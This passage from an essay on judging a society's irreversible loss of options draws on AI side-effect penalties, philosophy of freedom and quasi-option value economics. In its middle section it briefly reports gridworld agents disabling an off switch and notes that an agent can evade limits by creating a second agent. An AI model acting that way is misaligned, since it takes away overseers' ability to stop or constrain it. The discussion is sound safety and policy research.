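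If inaction means keeping everything as it is now, it amounts to the starting state baseline, which would bring back the interference in the sushi example. Villagers move to the city, parents stop teaching their children a minority language, and a religious order admits its last member. Each of these choices may close off a future for good, so an official trying to minimise lost options would have a reason to prevent all of them. For a single agent, the inaction baseline solves this by separating what the agent does from what everybody else does. But when we judge the whole society, the villagers and parents are part of it, so there is no "everybody else". Judging one government or company would restore the separation, but structural misalignment was supposed to cover cases in which no single actor is at fault.

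Another reading is that society continues with its present laws and trends. This resembles the stepwise baseline and shares its weakness about open doors. Once firms have begun to replace workers, further replacement is the default. A measure with good forecasts might count the loss of influence when the trend began, but it would give nobody a reason to stop the trend later. The gradual scenario of Kulveit and colleagues consists largely of such losses.

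The comparison could also be with a world that never adopted the technology. Krakovna pointed out on AXRP that the longer an agent has been acting, the less the world in which it never acted resembles the present one, and the less relevant it seems. Trying to return to that world could also be harmful. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing changes made long ago may do severe damage because other people have since made decisions that rely on them, as they have with electricity.

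A more promising idea comes from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, described in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), which compares an agent's performance with that of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. Extending this from performance to a society's lost options would mean asking which futures would remain open if people had kept making the decisions that AI systems now make. This at least fits the concern about steering, but somebody would have to work out which people would have decided, and what they would have chosen, after years in which the same systems had been shaping their opinions.

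A measure of lost options must also specify whose options count. Naiff and Goel call relative reachability and attainable utility "indexical" because they concern what the agent itself can bring about. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise observes that these methods protect the agent's own options. A ministry that used such a measure could preserve all its own options while its citizens lost nearly all of theirs. *From Emergence to Reversibility* instead counts the interventions still available to the people who supervise the AI agents, which comes closer to what a society would want to protect.

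### Do new options make up for lost ones?

The function *f* determines whether new options, such as the telephones that came with electricity, make up for lost ones. Suppose that change B closes six futures, as before, but also opens seven previously unreachable ones, so the list now has seventeen entries.

With the *truncated difference*, which relative reachability uses, *f*(*d*) is *d* when there is a loss and zero when there is a gain. B scores 6/17, or 0.35. Its seven new futures don't lower the score, because *f* sets each gain to zero before the sum. With the *absolute difference*, which attainable utility uses, gains and losses both add to the penalty, so B scores 13/17, or 0.76. If gains could cancel losses, B would score −1/17 and count as a slight improvement.

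Krakovna and colleagues explain the problem with letting gains cancel losses when they discuss *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. If one state becomes unreachable and a different one becomes reachable, the agent's empowerment may stay the same. A penalty on reduced empowerment would then be zero despite the loss. For example, a society that lost its free press but gained better television could incur no penalty.

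An experiment with an off switch gives a reason to penalise gained options as well as lost ones. In this gridworld, a switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables it. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when their relative reachability or attainable utility penalty counted only losses, but left it alone when the penalty counted all differences. An agent that disables the switch keeps options it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses ignores such gains. Penalising gains still seems perverse, since it would penalise a vaccine for letting people do things they couldn't do before. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising every difference can also stop an agent from making desirable changes.

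Something similar may be true of societies. If a company acquires the means to overrule a government, the worry is the company's new options, and a measure that counts only losses will reflect them only if it also tracks what everyone else has lost. Limiting gains might not work either. Naiff and Goel report that an agent can get around such a limit by creating a second agent, whose abilities don't count as the first agent's.

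Adding up gains and losses also hides who bears the losses. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that choosing the option with the best expected outcome doesn't guarantee each individual's safety. It counts someone as harmed when their outcome is strictly worse than it would have been under a milder or cheaper alternative, and it measures how often this happens and how much they lose. By that standard, a farming village that lost its living to electrification would count as harmed, no matter how many people in the cities gained telephones.

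Even a correct tally of gains and losses would not show which changes are gains. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It would choose a process that emits a small amount of poison over one that emits more oxygen. The penalty would also discourage it from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it discovered a free way to do so. Adjusting the penalty's weight, *β*, doesn't help, because the system would shut the plant down if the weight were high and release the poison if it were low. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) avoids this by penalising only negative effects, but its agent first has to estimate how good or bad each state is, which is the judgement the count was meant to replace.

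### Random goals and learned weights

The best evidence that lost options can be counted without judging their worth comes from *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli. They tested attainable utility in SafeLife, a large simulated world in which patterns of coloured cells grow and die according to simple rules. The agent earned rewards for tasks such as building grey patterns in marked areas. The reward didn't depend on the green patterns nearby. The researchers used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced after the agent had explored at random, so nobody had chosen it with the green cells in mind.

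In the task with the most unpredictable surroundings, the penalised agent did 39% as much damage to the green patterns as an agent without the penalty and collected 111% as much reward. Results elsewhere were weaker, and in a task about removing red cells the damage fell by only a quarter. With a much stronger penalty, the agent stopped moving. Turner and colleagues suspect that the method works because wrecking a pattern makes many different goals harder to achieve, so checking the agent's ability to achieve almost any one of them can detect the damage.

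Some losses are bad for nearly every purpose, which is a point in favour of neutral counting. If a society lost its clean water, most of its projects would become harder, and we could detect that without a theory of value. But many social changes help some purposes and hinder others. A motorway gives commuters more options and pedestrians fewer, and a goal picked at random could favour either group. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility with a method that accepts any scoring function and adjusts the strength of the penalty as the agent works. The method formally guarantees a limit on how often violations occur, but somebody still has to supply the scoring function.

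The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues takes a different route by asking why side effects matter at all. Its answer is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. Nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. The agent therefore receives an extra reward in proportion to

Σ *F*(*i*) · *V*ᵢ(*s*)

where *i* is a possible future task, *F*(*i*) is the probability of being asked to do it, and *V*ᵢ(*s*) is how well the agent could do it from the current state. On its own, this reward would again lead the agent to take food away from people, so Krakovna and colleagues add a baseline that filters the tasks. The agent gets no credit for keeping a task possible if it would have become impossible by default. In worlds without chance, the result gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

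The future-task agents did well in small worlds. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, they caused no side effects, while agents with no penalty and agents with a reversibility penalty both caused two per episode. The coins vanish when collected, so the reversibility agents lost their extra reward whatever they did and had no reason to be careful with the boxes. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and agents using an approximation averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the penalty. Listing every state was already impractical at that size, so nobody could do it for a society.

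*F* has the same role as the weights *w* but is easier to discuss because people can say what they might want to do later. In the experiments, *F* gave every goal state equal probability, so arranging flowers in the vase counted no more than leaving it upside down in a corner. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning *F* from human feedback, for example by having people compare outcomes and inferring what they prefer. They had made the same suggestion for the weights in relative reachability.

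On AXRP, Krakovna said that a task could deserve more weight because it is more likely to come up or because it is more important to people. Feedback about likelihood and feedback about importance could give a task different weights in a society whose AI systems influence what people want. If citizens had gradually stopped wanting to take part in politics, political tasks would be unlikely to come up, and a measure based on likelihood would record little loss when they became impossible.

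Krakovna also said in the interview that a measure which is both useful and "value agnostic" is probably impossible. If researchers have to learn human preferences anyway, they need a reason to use impact measures as well. She was not certain, but thought that keeping the low-impact part of an agent's reward separate might make the whole reward easier for people to inspect.

Researchers now ask similar questions about agents built on language models. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), they have mostly done so when evaluating finished agents, not when training them. *POLAR* (2026) scores agents' actions with software tools. An action receives the full weight annotators gave it if another action can exactly reverse it, less if the agent can only partly make up for it, and zero if it permanently uses something up. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents will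 use extra fuel to avoid killing animals that their instructions never mention. Its designers decided before the test began that the animals counted.

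## Should only options worth having count?

If someone has to decide which losses matter, a society could decide openly and count only the options that people have reason to value. This rule is the value relevance filter. Philosophers and economists have argued about a similar rule for decades, because measuring a person's freedom raises the same problem. When people say that one person is freer than another, or that a law has left everyone less free, they often treat freedom as something that comes in amounts. If it does, either every option adds to the amount or only some do.

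### Counting every option

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms:

1. Any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose.
2. A set of two options offers more freedom than a set with only one of them.
3. If an option belongs to neither of two sets, adding it to both leaves their ranking unchanged.

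Anyone who accepts all three axioms must rank sets by the number of options they contain, even though none of the axioms mentions counting. Suppose someone can travel by blue car, red car or train. By the first axiom, having only the red car offers as much freedom as having only the train. If we add the blue car to each, the third axiom implies that the two cars offer as much freedom as the blue car and the train. The same reasoning shows that any two sets of equal size offer equal freedom. By the second axiom, two options offer more freedom than one, and adding a new option to both sets shows that three offer more than two, and so on.

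Someone could accept all three axioms without noticing that they lead to the counting principle, which Pattanaik and Xu themselves called "naive". Garnett (2015) reports in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* that they pointed out that a blue car and a train seem to offer more freedom of choice than two cars that differ only in colour. Anyone who agrees has to give up at least one axiom. The third is the obvious candidate, since what a new option adds can depend on what is already in the set.

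### What the options are worth

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected more basically that counting options leaves out how good they are. A choice among three dreadful jobs would offer as much freedom as a choice among three excellent ones if only the number mattered. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, quotes Sen's example of a buyer who can have a certain car and is then also offered a similar car with a defective gearbox. The buyer can't do any better than before, so Sen thinks it reasonable to say that the buyer's opportunities have not really expanded. By the same reasoning, the buyer would lose nothing that matters if the defective car were no longer available.

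Sen thinks an option can matter even if people don't take it. In another of his examples, two people are starving. One has no food, and the other is fasting for religious reasons. Sen considers the person who is fasting better off overall, because that person could have chosen to eat. A society might likewise have reason to care about a future that it isn't going to choose. The value relevance filter allows for this, as long as somebody could sensibly want that future.

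The philosopher Charles Taylor gave a well-known example of how counting can mislead. His essay *What's wrong with negative liberty*, first published in 1979, compares Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had few traffic lights. (According to The Irish Times' *Mayor's passion for paint a bold metaphor for change in Albania*, the whole country had only about 3,000 cars in the mid-1980s.) British traffic lights stop large numbers of people every day, whereas only a minority worship in public, most of them about once a week. If we count the acts each country prevents, Albania might be the freer of the two. Taylor thought this absurd, because religion matters to people in a way that crossing a junction without stopping does not.

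A defender of counting can reply that Taylor counted the wrong things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes the philosopher Ian Carter's idea of counting combinations of acts. A law against worship doesn't make praying impossible, but someone who goes to prison for praying cannot also go to work, visit friends or travel that year, while a driver who stops at a red light loses a minute. The Albanian ban could therefore easily remove more combinations than the British lights. But this depends on how harsh the punishment is. If the police only held worshippers up for a minute, the ban would again look trivial, and Taylor's objection would apply again.

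Other liberals have stopped trying to measure freedom as a whole. Ronald Dworkin and, in his later work, John Rawls treated claims about equal or maximal freedom as shorthand for claims about whether a list of particular liberties is adequate. Values other than freedom determine what goes on the list. A society could likewise list particular futures, such as those in which citizens can vote out their government or children can learn their grandparents' language, and ignore the loss of any others.

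### Freedom as valuable in itself

Carter rejects this approach. His starting point in *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021), an interview about his work, is that liberals use freedom as an independent standard for judging laws and rights. For example, someone might defend private property by arguing that it gives people more freedom than communal property would. That defence is empty if "freedom" just means that nobody violates private property rights.

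Carter distinguishes two kinds of value. The freedom to practise a religion has *specific value* because of what religion does for people. It also has *non-specific value* simply as a freedom, whatever one thinks of religion. If freedoms had only specific value, nobody would need to ask how free a person is overall, because it would be enough to list the valuable things the person could do. Carter agrees with Dworkin and the philosopher Will Kymlicka that weighting options by their worth makes talk of overall freedom redundant. They conclude that we should stop talking about overall freedom, whereas Carter concludes that we should measure it without the weights, though he accepts that the worth of the options matters as well.

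His argument raises a difficulty for the value relevance filter. If a lost future counts only to the extent that it was worth having, then claiming that a society has lost options adds little to claiming that it has lost something good.

The two views differ over futures that nobody now wants. Suppose a society once had self-governing religious communes, the last members left contentedly, and new land laws now make it permanently impossible to found another. Under the filter, this loss counts only if someone still has reason to value such a life. If we extend Carter's view from persons to societies, which he does not do himself, people have lost some freedom regardless of what anyone thinks of communes. But this doesn't bring back the plain irreversibility test, because Carter cares about how much freedom people have overall, and a change that closes one option and opens several others can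 leave them freer.

Why would anyone mind losing an option that nobody wants? Garnett lists five reasons that liberals give for keeping the state neutral between its citizens' values, and most of them apply here:

- People's judgements about value may be mistaken, including their judgements about which futures will be worth having.
- Even a true belief does not amount to knowledge unless others can challenge it.
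- Everyone can learn from people who experiment with unusual ways of living.
- Acting on one's own judgement is part of a good life.
- It is wrong to coerce people for reasons that they reasonably reject.

Garnett points out that these reasons seem at first to favour variety over sheer number. Someone who may be wrong about the merits of a blue car is better protected by having a train as an alternative than by having a red car. A state that permits only heterosexual marriage but prints the licences in many fonts gives couples many options but very little variety. Garnett raises this as an objection to counting options, though he ultimately defends a role for number alongside other considerations. But the marriage example also shows that variety isn't a neutral substitute for worth, because anyone who says that the fonts add little variety has already judged which differences between marriages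 matter.

Pellegrino, who argues against Carter, thinks that the value of the actions people are free to perform can fully explain why freedom matters. On his account, freedom is an enabler, meaning that it has no value of its own but allows certain actions to have value. For example, handing over money is not generous if it is done under threat. This lets the filter count some options that nobody takes. If a change left people with no alternative to a devout life, their devotion might lose some of its worth, even if they would all have chosen it anyway.

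### A paradox about worthless options

It is tempting to combine the two positions and say that choice is valuable for its own sake, but that options no rational person would pick add nothing to this value. Gustafsson argues that the combination leads to a contradiction. His example concerns insurance:

1. Rational people differ about whether to buy insurance or go without. A person who can do either therefore has better freedom of choice than one who must buy.
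2. Suppose that free insurance becomes a third option. Adding an option can't make freedom of choice worse, so the three options are at least as good in this respect as the first two.
3. Every rational person prefers the free insurance to both of the others, so they add nothing to it. The free insurance alone is as good as all three.
4. It follows that someone who must take free insurance has better freedom of choice than someone who must buy insurance. But neither of them has any choice.

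Gustafsson resolves the contradiction by denying that freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, although he agrees that it is often useful. The philosopher Thomas Hurka would instead reject the third step, because he thinks that turning down a bad option is itself a valuable exercise of agency. Gustafsson replies with the case of an employer who lets an employee lower her salary as much as she likes. She can now turn down many possible pay cuts, but it is hard to see why that would be valuable.

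The third step has an unwelcome consequence for societies, whether or not one cares about the paradox. Suppose one future is better than every other by any reasonable standard. If inferior options add nothing, a society could lose all the others without losing anything that counts. It would pass the test even if nobody could leave the one path that remained. Its citizens would be unable to steer, which was the original worry. People disagree so much about values that few real futures are better by everyone's standard, but a government or company that believed it had found one could use the filter to excuse closing off the rest.

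### Losses that have no substitute

Futures may be good in different ways, which is one reason to resist a single ranking of them. Sunstein's second conception of irreversible harm develops this idea. Sunstein thinks that when people call the loss of a species irreversible, they often mean both that the loss is large and permanent and that the species was qualitatively distinctive and irreplaceable. Philosophers call such goods *incommensurable* because people don't value them on the same scale as money or one another. This doesn't make them infinitely valuable, since people will pay only so much to protect a beach and take only some precautions for their children.

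Sunstein borrows an example from the political theorist Robert Goodin: people may value a wild river for its origins and history, in which case an artificial watercourse would not replace it. The US Supreme Court made a similar point about money in a 1987 case from Alaska, observing that damages can seldom adequately remedy environmental injury. Sunstein reads this as implicitly recognizing incommensurability.

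Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, extends his two conceptions to medicine and public health, and the second also seems to fit the loss of a language. Suppose the last families who speak a valley's language raise their children in the national one. The national language is a good substitute for most practical purposes, and it gives the children access to more jobs and books, but it can't replace songs that rhyme only in the original. If linguists recorded the old language, later residents could learn it. Whether that would restore what the valley had lost depends, as with the river, on whether people valued the words themselves or an unbroken line of speakers. The parents may still be right to switch, but on Sunstein's view they would be wrong to simply subtract the loss of the old language from the gain in wages.

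A way of life can be even harder to replace, because one person can't keep it going alone. Herders need open pasture, neighbours who will share the work and young people who want to learn it. If these disappear, the option is lost even if a museum keeps the tools. Incommensurability also helps with the earlier puzzle about whether wine growing and rice farming are one future or two. If each offers its followers something they couldn't get from the other, that is a reason to treat them as two, although it doesn't measure how much either is worth.

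People can have reason to value such things without any plan to use them. Sunstein notes that many citizens would pay to preserve a remote island and its wildlife, and someone might feel the same about a language they will never speak. But uniqueness alone doesn't make a loss count. Hardly anyone would want to keep a disease just because it was one of a kind. Sunstein also admits that no particular policy follows from his second conception, since irreplaceable goods may be at stake on both sides. If the valley's elders kept the children at home to save the language, the children would miss out on lives that are just as hard to replace.

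### Letting the community decide

The environmental philosopher Bryan Norton proposed a way to choose among such losses without a general theory of value. In *Sustainability* (2005), he holds that a generation lives sustainably if it meets its own needs without closing off options that are important and valued for later generations. He contrasts this with the view of economists such as Robert Solow, who thought that each generation owes later ones a general capacity to live well, but no particular thing. On Solow's view, a community may cut down an old forest if it leaves its descendants enough wealth in return, whereas Norton thinks that a community can owe its descendants the forest itself.

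For Norton, the members of a community decide through public deliberation which features of the place where they live they want to pass on. They then choose measurable indicators for those features, watch what happens, and revise both the indicators and their aims as they learn. This would sensibly exclude many trivial losses. A fishing town could list clean water and a healthy stock of fish without worrying about the exact arrangement of its streets.

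The proposal works best for an identifiable community that shares a place. It is harder to apply to a whole society, where groups want to pass on different things and one group's valued option may be another's burden. Norton's procedure also depends on citizens being able to deliberate and act on the result, which is among the things people lose in the gradual scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe. A community can also deliberate well by its own standards and still value something terrible.

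### An option that nobody should have

Legal slaveholding is a good test of the filter. If a society abolishes slavery for good, it loses every future in which one person may lawfully own another, so abolition fails the plain test. Abolition would not count as a loss on a measure of overall freedom, because freed people gain far more than their former owners lose. But Carter holds that whether someone is free to do something doesn't depend on whether it is worth doing, and that freedom has value as such. On his view, the owners have lost something of value, though far less than the freed people gained.

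The value relevance filter gives the loss of slaveholding as an option a weight of zero. If the weight were small but positive, someone could inflate the loss by dividing it into variants, such as slaveholding on cotton plantations, on sugar plantations and in mines, and counting each one. With a weight of zero, the total stays at zero however many variants they count.

The filter reaches zero only under a stricter standard than the one it started with. The original standard counts an option if someone has reason to value it, and slaveholders had reason to value slavery because it made them rich. Under the stricter standard, the reason must be one that could justify the option to the people who would suffer under it. An owner could not justify slavery to an enslaved person by citing the owner's profits. This change gives the right answer, but it builds a moral judgement into the test.

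The example also shows that permanence can be an advantage. Sunstein observes that people sometimes choose to give up flexibility, like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. He suggests that one can see a constitution as this kind of commitment. The Thirteenth Amendment made the American ban on slavery harder to reverse by putting it beyond the reach of an ordinary vote in Congress. This counts against the amendment under the plain test but not under the filter, because nobody should have the option that became harder to recover.

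### Does the filter need the agreement it was supposed to replace?

Slaveholding is an easy case today because nearly everyone condemns it, but voters in a slave state in 1850 who followed Norton's procedure might have listed it as an option to protect. The main objection to value relevance is that it is circular. The irreversibility criterion was attractive because people don't agree on a goal by which to judge a society, yet to apply the filter they have to agree on which futures are worth having. If they can agree, they could simply ask whether society is heading towards one of those futures. If they can't, each side will filter the losses by its own values and reach the conclusion it already held.

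Carter makes a similar complaint about theories that build a view of justice into the definition of freedom. He thinks Robert Nozick, a libertarian, and Dworkin, an egalitarian, both do this, so neither can appeal to freedom to show what is wrong with the other's theory of justice. Two political parties that each defined "lost option" by their own values would have the same problem.

A defender of the filter can reply that it needs much less agreement than a goal does, because people can agree on what is worthless without agreeing on what is best. A nun, a stockbroker and a farmer may disagree widely about what makes a good society, but all three can agree that it should not include slavery. They could then leave slaveholding out of the count and still count every future they disagree about.

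Carter distinguishes a *value-free* concept, which has no ethical terms in its definition, from a *value-neutral* one, which doesn't imply that any one of a given set of ethical positions is superior to the rest. Neutrality therefore depends on which positions are in the set. A test that excludes slavery is not value-free, but it can be neutral between the nun, the stockbroker and the farmer. Carter wants a value-free measure of freedom, so he would not accept the test as one. Garnett is more accommodating, arguing that liberals need neutrality on a substantial range of disputes, not on all of them. He quotes the philosopher Matthew Kramer, who says that people's judgements about which freedoms matter are fallible but very often correct.

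The reply therefore answers the charge of circularity in cases like slaveholding, but it helps much less with ordinary changes. If the test excludes only options that everyone considers worthless, a broad-gauge railway network still counts, because some engineers thought it better, and so does a life without electricity, because a few people would prefer it. Abolition would pass this test, but the Gauge Act and electrification would still fail. If the test instead counted only options that everyone values, losing the broad-gauge network would no longer be a problem, but neither would the death of a minority language that only its speakers cared about.

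Most disputed options lie between these extremes. To judge them, people need weights as well as a list of exclusions, as the designers of impact measures did. Garnett thinks philosophers can in principle work out how much extra weight to give the more valuable liberties by arguing about how strong the reasons for neutrality are. He may be right, but he also says that liberals typically disagree about this.

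Unanimity is also easily broken. A single person who still wanted to own slaves could make slaveholding count again as a lost option, unless the others dismissed that person's values as unreasonable. They would be right to do so, but they would be relying on a moral standard, not just on agreement.

Every possible society contains some injustice, so if one bad feature made a whole future worthless, no future would be worth protecting. It makes more sense to compare a future that has a bad feature with a similar one that lacks it. A plantation society without slavery is better than the same society with it, so losing the version with slavery takes away nothing of value if the version without it is still reachable. Where the good and bad features can't be separated, people have to weigh them against each other, and they may disagree about the result.

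The filter works better in the gradual scenario than in the railway case. People who disagree about almost everything else can agree that citizens should have some influence over their government, if only so that their own side sometimes wins. They can count the permanent loss of that influence without sharing any other goal, provided the change has not already altered what they value. They will find it harder to agree on which kinds of influence to keep. One group may be glad to let AI systems set interest rates while another sees this as giving up self-government, so the two groups will disagree about what their society has lost.

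## What if nobody yet knows which options will be worth having?

To apply the value relevance filter, people must judge which futures are worth keeping, but sometimes they can't know yet. The group that would let AI systems set interest rates and the group that objects are both partly guessing how it would turn out. If they will know more in ten years, even someone who suspects the present arrangement is worse has a reason to keep it available until then.

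Economists developed this argument in the 1970s for decisions about wild land. Loggers who clear a tropical forest gain timber and farmland, whose value is fairly predictable. The value of the forest they destroy is harder to predict, because researchers may yet find a medicine in one of its plants. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, uses this example and concedes that research might show the forest to be worth less than people now think, but says the prospect of better research is still a reason to conserve more of it in the meantime.

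Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, identified a flaw in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The analysis replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages and approves a project if the total is positive. This assumes planners must decide everything today. If they can leave a forest standing and decide later with better information, the averages understate the value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount *quasi-option value*.

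The "quasi" distinguishes quasi-option value from an older idea, *option value*. The economist Burton Weisbrod used that term in 1964 for what people would pay, beyond the average benefit they expected, to keep something available that they might never use. For example, someone who may never visit Sequoia National Park might still support a tax to maintain it. Later research traced this extra amount to risk aversion, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) notes that it can be positive or negative. Quasi-option value is never negative, and it exists even for a planner who cares only about average outcomes.

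Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, related quasi-option value to the value of information. On this definition, quasi-option value is the value of learning about the future, provided one has not yet taken the irreversible step.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering whether to permanently hand a public function, such as deciding disability claims, to AI systems. The change would bring a benefit of 10 now, because claimants would get decisions sooner. Later, it would be equally likely to go well and bring a further benefit of 20, or to go badly and bring a loss of 24. Leaving the function with human officials has a value of 0 throughout, and if the government waits, it can still hand the function over later.

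| Choice | Now | Later, if the change would go well | Later, if it would go badly | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over now | 10 | 20 | −24 | 8 |
| Wait, and learn before choosing | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the government learns the truth in time, it will hand the function over only if the change would go well, so waiting gives it a 50% chance of a payoff of 20. If it learns nothing while waiting, it faces the same gamble as before, but without the early benefit. That gamble is worth −2 on average, so the government turns it down and ends up with 0.

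If *L* is the later value of the handover and E is the average over the two outcomes, the two ways of waiting are worth

with learning: E[max(*L*, 0)] = 10

without learning: max(E[*L*], 0) = 0

Quasi-option value is the difference, 10. It can't be negative, because choosing after learning the outcome is, on average, at least as good as choosing before.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann 1985) describes this amount as a kind of tax on the irreversible step. A government that ignored the possibility of learning would compare 8 with 0 and hand the function over. With a charge of 10 for doing so, it would compare −2 with 0 and correctly choose to wait.

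The quasi-option value is 10, but waiting is only 2 better than handing the function over now. The 2 comes from a different measure, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment. Fisher argued that the two measures were equivalent, but *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) shows that they generally differ. Fisher and Hanemann stress that quasi-option value emerges from an analysis that allows for learning, so adding 10 to the result of that analysis would count it twice.

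The case for waiting rests wholly on learning. The handover is just as permanent if the government will learn nothing, and the bad outcome is just as bad, but then it should act at once, because 8 is better than 0. (Permanence matters too: if officials could take the function back for free, they could hand it over now and see what happened.)

Learning a little may not be enough either. Suppose the government commissions an inquiry that gives the right answer with probability *q*, whichever answer is right, and then follows its advice. Waiting is then worth 22*q* − 12, which is more than 8 only if *q* is above 10/11, so an inquiry that was right nine times out of ten would not justify the delay.

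Whether to wait also depends on the odds. If the chance of a good outcome were 60%, handing over now would be worth 12.4 and waiting to learn would be worth 12, so the government should go ahead even though quasi-option value would still be 9.6. This is consistent with Arrow and Fisher, who said that irreversibility reduces the benefits of a project, which planners then balance against its costs "in the usual way". Graham-Tomasi adds that the government has no reason to wait for findings if every possible finding would lead it to the same decision.

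### What it costs to keep options open

In an essay on hard-to-reverse decisions, Schubert and Garfinkel (2017) apply this reasoning to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with the resources they have. One of their examples is whether the movement should ally itself with a political party. They point out that being able to reverse a decision is worth nothing to people who are already certain how good each choice is, or to people who can never find out. So someone who argues that nobody will ever know whether AI systems should run a public function can't appeal to quasi-option value to oppose letting them.

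Most decisions fall somewhere in between, and for these it matters what is lost by waiting. In the example, claimants lose the early benefit of 10. Some of their losses may be permanent in a stronger sense than Sunstein's lost afternoon, since a claimant who waits too long for money may lose a home. A contributor who later recommended the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly hoped that people would not worry so much about irreversibility that they left useful money unspent.

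Keeping options open sometimes means acting before learning more. Sunstein contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn". A government may cut emissions first and study the damage afterwards, because the cuts preserve its options. But the cuts have irreversible costs too, so the argument from flexibility can support either cutting now or waiting.

Delay may also fail to preserve the option. Schubert and Garfinkel observe that if a movement keeps getting the chance to take an irreversible step, and the probability of taking it never falls below some minimum above zero, the movement will almost certainly take it eventually. With a 2% chance each year, the chance within a century is about 87%. Societies with many ministries also face the "unilateralist's curse", which Schubert and Garfinkel take from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg. If any one member of a group can act for everybody, the keenest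 member decides, and the step becomes more likely as the group grows. Waiting therefore preserves an option only if something stops impatient members from acting alone.

Some evidence also suggests that people enjoy open options less than they expect. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review of psychological research, reports that people want to be able to reverse their decisions but feel less satisfaction and more regret after reversible decisions than after irreversible ones. This is not a good reason for societies to close off their options, because how individuals feel after making a choice is a poor guide to whether the choice was right. People may be content with a bad decision because they have stopped thinking about the alternatives. In a society, those who make a decision are also often not those who live with it. The officials who hand over disability claims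 might feel better for having settled the matter, but a claimant whom the system wrongly rejects ten years later would want them to be able to reopen it.

### When the prospect of learning favours acting now

So far, people have learned by waiting. But sometimes they can learn what they need to know only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann call this *dependent learning* and give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. In such cases, the prospect of learning is a reason to go ahead with at least part of a project. Fisher and Hanemann think these cases are less common than critics suppose, since biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest.

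AI systems may often be more like the oil. Officials can test a system on old claims, but they may not discover how claimants and staff adapt to it until it decides real ones. How many decisions they should hand over depends on how many it takes to learn this. If a trial in one district would reveal nearly everything, they have no reason to start with the whole country.

There is a more technical exception even when learning doesn't depend on acting. Expecting to learn more tends to favour flexible choices, which economists call the *irreversibility effect*. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that this effect always holds when the choice is all or nothing. If one choice fixes everything that follows and the other leaves both possibilities open, the prospect of better information can only strengthen the case for the open one.

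Many decisions come in degrees, however. Let *x* be how much a society does now, for instance how much farmland it leaves unpaved. Let *J*(*x*, *π*) be the best average result it can achieve if it does *x* now and later holds the beliefs *π* about the uncertain facts, and let *J*ₓ be how much that result improves when *x* increases slightly. Under some technical assumptions, Epstein's conditions are:

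- If *J*ₓ is convex in *π*, the prospect of better information raises the best *x* or leaves it unchanged.
- If *J*ₓ is concave in *π*, the prospect of better information lowers the best *x* or leaves it unchanged.
- If *J*ₓ is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the information.

Better information makes people's later beliefs more spread out, because they may become much more confident or much less, but their average belief stays the same. Spreading out the inputs to a convex function without changing their average raises the function's average value. So in the convex case, expecting to learn more makes a little extra *x* more valuable.

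Epstein's planner, who can turn farms into highways but not highways back into farms, meets the convex condition. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land it makes sense to pave now. A person deciding how much to save may not meet the condition, because the prospect of learning has two opposing effects. Spending is irreversible, so someone who will soon know more about investments has a reason to save more and keep those choices open. But better information also means that each unit of savings will do more good later, so the person can afford to spend more today. In Epstein's model, which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly people dislike gambling with a given share of their wealth. The prospect of learning increases saving when relative risk aversion is below 1, reduces it above 1, and makes no difference at exactly 1.

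Climate policy is a more important exception. Ulph and Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), found that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither the convex nor the concave condition, so Epstein's theorem can't be used to determine whether the prospect of learning calls for larger or smaller emissions cuts. They then added learning and irreversibility to an existing numerical model. For most of the values they tried, governments that expected to learn more about the damage should cut emissions *less* now than governments that did not. A plausible reason is that later governments can offset today's extra emissions by emitting less. The permanence of the gas matters only if they would want to remove some of what is already in the atmosphere.

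Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that, for goods whose consumption may do harm later, scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's *prudence* (roughly, how much more they save when the future becomes riskier) is greater than twice their absolute risk aversion. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that the real exceptions are unusual and probably of little practical importance. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* likewise finds that the effect holds more widely than people generally recognise, though it fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

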